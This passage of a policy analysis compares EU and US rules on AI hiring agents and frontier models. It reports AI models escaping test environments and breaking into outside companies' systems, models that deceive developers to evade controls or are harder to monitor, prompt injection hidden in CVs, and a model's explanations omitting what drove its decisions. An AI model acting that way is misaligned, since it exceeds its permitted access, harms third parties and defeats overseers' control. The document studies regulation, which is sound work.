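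This is a good reason to make the inventory of actions they recommend. A builder can't decide which actions need approval until it has listed them. The list also shows which laws apply. In their classification, a recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk and also raises questions under the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A sales agent that sends personalised emails mainly has to meet transparency and privacy rules, even if it uses the same model.

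### Would better standards be enough?

Technical standards turn the Act's broad duties into specifications that engineers can follow. In a June 2025 report, quoted by Nannini and colleagues, The Future Society concluded that the standards in development would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This criticism concerns the standards, and the Act itself might still be adequate.

Nannini and colleagues think the Act already deals with the risks of agents in principle, and that standards have to work out the details. The draft risk management standard, for instance, requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy. Gardhouse and Oueslati sound more critical, but they also accept that the Act applies to agents in principle. They mainly propose standards that cover agents explicitly and guidance from the AI Office, neither of which requires changing the law.

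A standard could largely answer their objection about accuracy. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so no single output is correct, but parts of the task do have correct answers. For example, a family's income is either below the limit or not, and an evaluator can count how often the agent gets this wrong. Deciding which eligible family should go first takes judgement, and for that part the standard could require a comparison of waiting times between groups.

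The Act's omission of prompt injection also seems fixable. Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that its list of attacks on high-risk systems includes older threats such as *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection. A prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a CV, is close enough to an adversarial example that a standard could reasonably cover both.

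Other gaps come from the Act's scope, which a standard can't extend. Most private employers don't have to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, a gap that Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise. The scope also leaves out an office agent whose vendor has excluded hiring, and an agent that chooses a freelancer while carrying out another task. The existing text is therefore mostly adequate for an agent sold for hiring, but not for one that hires somebody in the course of other work.

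They would also prefer continuous monitoring to occasional impact assessments. The Commission could partly address this by including regular log checks in the template it is preparing for these assessments. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers that must carry out the assessments will have to use the final version.

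It is harder to assign responsibility for harm that several agents cause together. If a dozen flat-hunters' agents flood a landlord with messages, each agent may have behaved acceptably. The code of practice acknowledges risks that emerge between agents, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance on how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for doing so.

### The discrimination duties start last

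Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk duties for hiring systems would have started on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission gained its power to enforce the rules for GPAI models. The Digital Omnibus moved the duties for hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and the high-risk duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the date for enforcing the GPAI rules.

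For 16 months, the Commission can act against a model provider while the builder of a hiring agent has no duties under the high-risk rules. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Suppose a recruitment agent writes to 45 men and five women in spring 2027. A woman it passed over could use ordinary discrimination law against the employer, but she couldn't rely on the Act's requirements for bias checks or logs, because they wouldn't yet apply. If the same agent broke into a résumé bank's servers and ran on an upper-tier model, the model's provider might have to report a serious incident, and the AI Office could demand an explanation.

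The transparency rules help a little in the meantime. The agent has to tell the fifty people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't have to explain how it chose them or notify the people it passed over.

The Commission might be able to do more under the model rules. Its August 2026 statement on enforcement included "threats to fundamental rights" among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, so the Commission could now ask one of them about biased hiring. But when it first used its new powers in late August, it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

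### Agents that left their test environments

None of the incidents behind the first major enforcement cases involved discrimination. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

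OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission some documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen said such requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk, the Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

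The Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident, in May. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as evaluation results.

### Does the Act apply to testing?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or a system into service. Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over whether this covers an agent that escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks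 the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act's reporting rules.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Although the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, that exception is a poor fit for a model that breaks out of a test by itself, because the model isn't being tried out for any purpose. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, suggests that technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may still count as development.

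The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* describes the two OpenAI models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which suggests that Sol had already been released. An exemption for testing before release shouldn't protect later tests of a released model. Soares reports that the Commission also maintains that the duty to manage systemic risk lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Scannell's reading seems more persuasive for a new model that no customer has used.

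Companies also use agents they haven't released publicly for their own everyday work. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally. On that view, an AI company that used such an agent to screen its own job applicants couldn't rely on the testing exemption, though the high-risk duties for that use wouldn't start until December 2027.

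### Formal investigations

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

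The AI Office has limited staff for this. In July it had 145 people, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission had proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. If the hacking cases take most of the staff's time, questions about biased hiring may have to wait, even where the model rules already allow them.

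Regulators' choice of remedy will also matter. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a market restriction by shutting down one model and using another. Pandit suggested that regulators could require specific safeguards, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. Restricting access would be fairly easy for a model in testing. But a recruitment agent needs the internet to search external résumé banks and write to candidates, so its builder would have to limit which sites and accounts it could reach.

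## How have US decision-making laws treated language models and agents?

Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024, but two years later replaced it with one that imposes much lighter duties. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software contributed to a decision against them, and to let those people challenge the decision. If a company builds a recruitment agent and sells it in both Colorado and the EU, its Colorado duties start on 1 January 2027, and it has until December 2027 to prepare for the EU's high-risk duties.

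### Colorado's first attempt

Senate Bill 24-205 was the country's first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of care, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that disfavour a protected group. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

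An employer using such a system would have had to run a risk management programme and write an impact assessment. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, discrimination risks, data, evaluation metrics and monitoring plan. The employer would have had to repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification.

Colorado's 2024 act was a fairness-era rule, but its scope suited the office agent better than the EU's does. The act exempted chatbots that had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but a chatbot lost the exemption if, once deployed, it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A manager who typed "fill this vacancy" could therefore have made the agent high-risk, whatever the vendor's instructions said. The employer, which knows the job and can test the agent on it, would have had to do the impact assessment. The Colorado General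 Assembly limited the vendor's own duty to foreseeable risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses".

### What replaced it

Colorado never put this into practice. Lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026, and in March a working group supported by Governor Jared Polis proposed a replacement (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). Senators introduced the new bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

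Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules* (2026) lists what disappeared: the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer must instead:

- give notice that it uses a covered tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough
- explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the person
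- tell the person how to get and correct inaccurate data
- offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

The act requires developers to give deployers documents on the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. It doesn't require anyone to compare outcomes between groups, but ordinary discrimination law still applies, and complying with the act is no defence under that law.

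These duties suit general-purpose systems in one respect. Each concerns a single decision about a single person, so nobody has to name the affected group in advance or choose a benchmark for a model with thousands of uses. But a pattern across decisions can stay hidden even if every letter is accurate. Suppose an agent marks down career gaps and selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. A rejected woman learns that her career gap counted against her, but not that the agent selected women at a lower rate than men.

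### Does the new act cover the vacancy-filling agent?

The act applies to *automated decision-making technology*, which processes personal data and produces output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The technology must *materially influence* a consequential decision, which means its output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people, recommending them or narrowing the options.

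The agent's interview suggestions are recommendations, so they should count under Colorado's act. The act should also cover an employer that gave a score the same weight as several other factors, though Local Law 144 might not. Colorado's act excludes advertising, so it doesn't cover drafting and placing the advertisement. It also excludes routine scheduling, such as putting agreed interviews in a calendar.

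Written assessments are harder to classify. The act leaves out tools that summarise information for a person to review, unless they produce a score, recommendation "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules under the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposes detailed standards for how companies explain and review such decisions. The department's accompanying *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would define an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. "Managed a team of 12 for three years" would then be a summary, and "seems ready to lead" an inference. This distinction is sensible, and it would cover a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, which New York's law doesn't clearly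 cover. But a summary that contains no opinion can still influence a manager by leaving out one of the applicant's qualifications.

The outreach, in which the agent wrote to 45 men and five women, is the hardest step to classify under the act. The act excludes "search", and an employer could argue that looking through a résumé bank counts as search. The better reading is probably that choosing fifty people to contact affects their selection for a job. The act protects anyone whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates, even if they haven't applied. But on that reading, the employer might owe an explanation to each of the 1,950 people in the bank whom the agent didn't contact. A court could well prefer the employer's narrower reading to avoid that result.

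The act doesn't cover freelancers, such as the web designers and plumbers in the earlier examples, because it applies only to work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". The EU's high-risk list does include their kind of work.

### When a vendor forbids hiring

The 2026 act has its own exemption for technology that gives consumers information, recommendations or other content in natural language. To qualify, the technology must have an acceptable use policy that forbids using its content in consequential decisions, and it must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions.

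A vendor can meet the policy condition with one sentence. It may not control the other condition, because the act refers to what "a person" intends, not the developer specifically. A manager who tells an AI assistant to pick interviewees arguably has the intention the act describes, and the employer would then lose the exemption. If courts decide that only the vendor's intention matters, a vendor could keep its product exempt while customers routinely ignored its policy. The 2024 act avoided this question because its test was what the tool did in practice.

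Even if the law covers the employer, the vendor may have no duty to give it documentation. That duty applies only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool to influence consequential decisions. An employer that used a tool for hiring despite the vendor's ban would have to explain a rejection without any right to the vendor's documents, much as under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act.

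The company that trained the underlying model may not count as a developer. A firm that makes a component is a developer if it designs or markets the component for use in a covered tool, but not if somebody builds the component into such a tool without the firm's "actual knowledge". Suppose a company sells access to its language model to 10,000 businesses and 200 of them use it to screen job applicants. The company has no duties unless it knows about those 200, which gives it a reason not to ask how its customers use the model.

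The Department of Law's August draft would have required a company that builds other companies' models into its own product (a *midstream developer*) to obtain the upstream developer's documents and pass them down this chain. One of the draft's examples is an application built on a third party's language model. The requirement helps only if the documents exist, and a model company that isn't a developer under the act doesn't have to write them.

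The Department of Law acknowledged that the act doesn't explicitly address deployers that rely on a tool someone else operates. It asked who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. The same question applies to many agents, because they run on their vendor's computers.

### Updates and version numbers

Colorado's replacement law deals with changing systems better than most of the older rules. It defines a *material update* as any new version, patch or revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's performance in its intended use. The definition includes changes to model parameters and default settings. A vendor that swaps the language model inside a recruitment agent will usually have to notify the employer within a reasonable time.

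Developers must keep their version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and a rejected applicant can ask which version the employer used. Those records would let an auditor separate the results of an old version from those of a new one. But the act doesn't require an audit, or a new test after an update. It also doesn't clearly cover changes that involve no update, such as changes to an agent's memory.

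### The argument over "materially influence"

The act left many details to the attorney general. The August proposal offered two tests for when a tool's output is too minor to count, and according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the regulators wanted help choosing between them. Under the stricter test, an employer could disregard an output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while under the looser one it could disregard any output that wasn't a substantial factor.

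Suppose a recruiter weights an agent's recommendation at 20% and her own interview at 80%. The stricter test would cover the agent, since 20% of the decision isn't trivial, but the looser test might not, since the interview played a significantly larger role. The looser test would bring back some of the discretion that let New York employers exempt themselves.

Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office chose the looser test in its October draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business federation for which Crenshaw wrote the comments, supported that choice but objected to an accompanying presumption. If the decision-maker reviewed a tool's output about a person and the decision matched it, the state would presume that the output had affected the decision. Crenshaw argues that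 this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would always trigger the presumption.

But the employer can rebut the presumption and is the only party with the evidence. A recruiter who read the CV herself and had the authority to disagree can record both facts. An agent makes this harder when it also decides what she reads. If it shows her 20 of 400 applications, she can explain how she judged those 20, but she made no independent judgement of the other 380.

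Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and kept a presumption of this kind. Staney thinks few hiring teams have written down what their human review consists of.

### Can an employer explain what a language model did?

Under the August draft, a company that couldn't accurately give the principal reasons for a bad outcome would break the law. Citing "internal standards" wouldn't be enough. If the tool had inferred something about the applicant, such as her social class from her address and past jobs, the employer would have to name the inference and the data behind it.

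A lender using a credit score with 20 inputs can often work out what changed a decision. A language model can write an explanation, but it may leave out what changed the decision, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in experiments by Karvonen and Marks. If the law requires decisions to be explained "accurately", a strict reading might therefore rule out language models for many decisions, while a lenient one would accept any plausible explanation. Employers could reduce the problem by having the model check specific criteria, such as whether an applicant has a required licence, and then applying fixed rules to its answers.

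Human review may come too late to help a rejected applicant. The August draft gave employers 45 days to finish a review and required them to suspend the bad outcome in the meantime "where possible", so somebody else may have the job by then. The draft also barred employers from using automated tools in the review, which makes sense when a tool's assessment is in dispute but could be expensive. If 380 applicants are rejected, 10% ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 19 hours of a trained person's time for one vacancy.

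Businesses mostly objected to the cost and the timetable. Crenshaw asked that the duties begin at least 12 months after publication, and thought it infeasible to name every source of personal data, including a data broker's suppliers. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise wasn't binding. Technology, banking and other groups also raised conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

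By contrast, the consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. The looser influence test partly supports that warning.

Enforcement may matter more than either set of objections. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests that enforcement on this scale will find few of the employers that say nothing.

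### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only where technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

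The amount of work the manager does can therefore decide which state's rules apply:

| What the manager does | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent reject applicants by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Approves the agent's choices without reading any CVs | Covered | Probably covered |
| Reads the CVs and the agent's advice, and can disagree | Presumed covered if the decision matches the advice, but the employer can rebut this | Not covered |
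| Makes and records a decision before seeing the advice | Probably not covered | Not covered |

California's test would miss many tools that score CVs, because a recruiter usually looks at the score and then decides. It may fit agents better, since employers buy them to get work done without supervising each step. A company could still avoid the rules by adding a real reviewer, which is acceptable if the reviewer has time to do the job, but not if they see only candidates the agent has already picked.

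Covered businesses must describe the technology before they use it, and either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception covers tools that employers use solely to assess whether applicants can do a job, if the tools work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers who want to rely on the exception therefore have a reason to test for bias. A recruitment agent that also searches for candidates and negotiates salaries probably wouldn't qualify, because it does more than assess ability.

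Coverage in California also depends on a business's size. The rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no such threshold and also applies to nonprofits.

### Banks and "novel" AI

Bank regulators left language models and agents out altogether. Since 2011, federal guidance had told banks how to manage *model risk*, the chance of losses or bad decisions from a faulty model. Banks were supposed to have someone other than the developer check whether a model was sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it.

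In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as letter SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the broad ideas of testing, validation and monitoring, but it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

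The guidance covers a statistical formula that a bank uses to estimate whether borrowers will repay. If the bank replaces the formula with an agent that reads each application and recommends a decision, the guidance no longer applies, although the agent is harder to test and its behaviour may change more often. The regulators had some reason for this distinction. Their definition of a model involves turning data into "quantitative estimates", which a bank can compare with later defaults. An agent's emails and recommendations don't always have a correct answer to compare them with.

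The exclusion also changes less than it seems to, because the new guidance isn't binding. The OCC states that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A careful bank can still apply the same principles to its agents. Examiners lose more, because they no longer have an agreed list of questions to ask about agents. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance.

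The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against borrowers and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. Neither law has an exception for language models, so banks that use them must still comply. Colorado lets a lender meet the state's disclosure rules with the notice it sends under federal law, if that notice includes the extra information the state requires.

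In April the three agencies said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That could lead to guidance that fits these systems. The guidance would need to cover what an agent is allowed to do as well as how accurate it is, because an agent with access to customers' accounts can cause losses without making a bad prediction.

### Can the vendor be the employer's agent?

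General discrimination law doesn't depend on any definition of AI, so it is a useful fallback. Its main weakness is that it was written to regulate employers, while the people who understand a hiring tool often work for its vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, tests whether applicants can sue the vendor directly.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, arguing that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

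Federal law covers an employer's "agents", in the old legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could pursue the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. Employers had allegedly given Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. The judge distinguished this from software that only carries out an employer's own criteria. She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, but let the disparate impact claims continue.

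In May 2025 the judge also allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had said in a court filing that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did.

The theory applies well to a recruitment agent, because an employer that tells one to find and shortlist candidates has delegated more of the hiring process than Mobley alleged. The theory also avoids much of the argument about intended purpose, since the court looks at the function the employer delegated.

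The argument that a vendor is the employer's legal agent is weaker for the general office agent. Legal agency normally requires both sides to agree to the arrangement, and a vendor that forbids using its product for hiring can say it never agreed to do that work. The company that trained the underlying model could argue that it had no relationship with the employer. Either way, the employer would remain liable for its own decisions.

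Colorado's 2026 act draws a similar line for claims under state discrimination law. A developer can be liable along with the deployer, but only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. A court must divide the fault between them. The act also voids contract terms that shift liability for one party's discriminatory conduct to the other. This protects a small employer from a vendor's standard contract, unless the employer used the tool for something the vendor never offered and the vendor met its documentation duties.

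### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's remaining claims rely on disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, in the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

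The order's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their hiring by race, which is discrimination. An employer worried about a low impact ratio might quietly lower its standards for one group instead of checking whether the test is sound. Supporters of disparate impact reply that employers can already defend a test that the job requires, and that neutral rules can exclude people unintentionally.

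Supporters of disparate impact have a stronger argument when employers use software, because there may be nobody at the company who knows why a model rejects certain people. Disparate impact also covers problems that a paired test misses, such as a model that marks down career gaps. Proving such a case requires the employer's records, which the EEOC was better placed than most applicants to get.

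The government's concern about racial preferences is also a reason to want employers to test for bias. Comparing groups is one of the few ways to find bias like the preference for Black applicants that Karvonen and Marks measured.

The executive order couldn't repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, and states can enforce their own laws, but both will often lack the help of the federal investigators who used to collect the evidence.

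### Federal opposition to state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

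The order's two main reasons were that fifty different sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws would force companies to build ideological bias into their models. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, suggesting that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could make AI models produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

The complaint about different rules has some merit, since an employer that hires in New York, Colorado and California already has to apply three tests for whether the same agent is covered. But Congress hadn't passed a national rule to replace the state rules, and an executive order can't override state law by itself. States have long had their own discrimination and consumer protection laws, and defenders of state AI laws argue that people shouldn't have to wait for Congress before those protections cover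 software.

Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care against *unlawful* discrimination, and an employer can justify an unequal result if the practice is necessary for the job. The claim about false results would be a fair objection to a law that required equal selection rates, since even a perfectly accurate tool may not produce them, but the act didn't require them.

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued over the 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension seems to matter most for the last months of 2026, because the old act's duties were due to start on 30 June and most of the replacement takes effect only on 1 January. After that, xAI will be challenging a duty of care that Colorado has already repealed, unless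 it turns its case against the new disclosure rules.

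## What do US frontier AI laws and bills require instead?

Colorado's act applies when software influences a decision about a person. Since 2024, US lawmakers have also been writing a second kind of AI law, which covers the most capable models, often called *frontier models*, and is meant to prevent mass deaths, large cyberattacks and similar catastrophes. A company whose model can both screen job applicants and write software could have duties under both kinds of law, though these duties overlap very little.

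### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed the first major attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, make sure they could shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling *critical harm*, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered agents, since it included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

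Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky work, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that harm depends on how people use a model.

That objection is strongest against the bill's release test. A developer can measure how well a model finds weaknesses in software, but not how likely someone is to use it to shut down a hospital, because that depends on who gets access to the model and how well the hospital protects its computers. SB 1047 would have required developers to judge the harm itself, so they would have had to guess about hospitals they didn't know.

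### What three states passed

After the controversy, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold is a *frontier developer*. If the company and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it is a *large frontier developer* with extra duties.

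A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, the company explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to any it finds, protects the model from theft, and uses outside evaluators. The company also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from frontier models it uses internally.

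The law is concerned with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
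- evading the control of its developer or user

Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 largely avoids the problem with SB 1047's release test. A company has to explain how it judges risk and then do what it said it would, but it doesn't have to show that a disaster is unlikely. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that promises little can easily comply. SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit.

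New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the bill for mixing up two kinds of AI. That version defined AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would suit a CV scorer, but its rules about stolen *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, were clearly meant for generative systems.

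Illinois passed its own act in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, although OpenAI once called for licences for powerful models.

### A biased recruitment agent and an escaped one

Suppose thousands of employers use the same recruitment agent, and its bias costs 100,000 women an average of $20,000 each in lost pay. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53. The developer still wouldn't have to assess or report this risk, because the loss is spread over thousands of separate decisions, it probably isn't property damage, and biased shortlisting isn't one of the listed kinds of conduct.

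An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers is much closer to what the drafters had in mind. But it may not count as a critical safety incident if nobody gets hurt, because California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

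The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft of a federal law, didn't require actual harm in its definition of an incident, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out the state laws' provision on deception. A good definition would cover both break-ins that hurt nobody and models that deceive their developers, since these are the warnings a regulator most needs.

### Most Claude models are under the line

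All of these duties depend on a model being trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and many of the best models used fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes the training that follows the first large run, so the models weren't below the threshold because Anthropic left that training out.

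The earlier formula for training compute gives an idea of how large such a model can be. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs about:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just under the threshold. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so the threshold would cover the first model to have it but not an equally capable model a year later.

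Compute also doesn't track ability closely across different kinds of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the later stage, reinforcement learning, had improved. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 compared with 149. Anthropic ran these tests with different settings, so small differences between scores mean little.

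The revenue test in SB 53 doesn't solve this. Revenue determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties, but the duties concern frontier models. Anthropic is a large frontier developer if it has trained one model above the compute threshold, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks its Mythos and Fable models probably qualify. It would then need a safety framework, and employees who reported catastrophic dangers would have legal protection. But SB 53 wouldn't require a risk summary for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or an incident report if that model escaped. A rival that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however much it earned.

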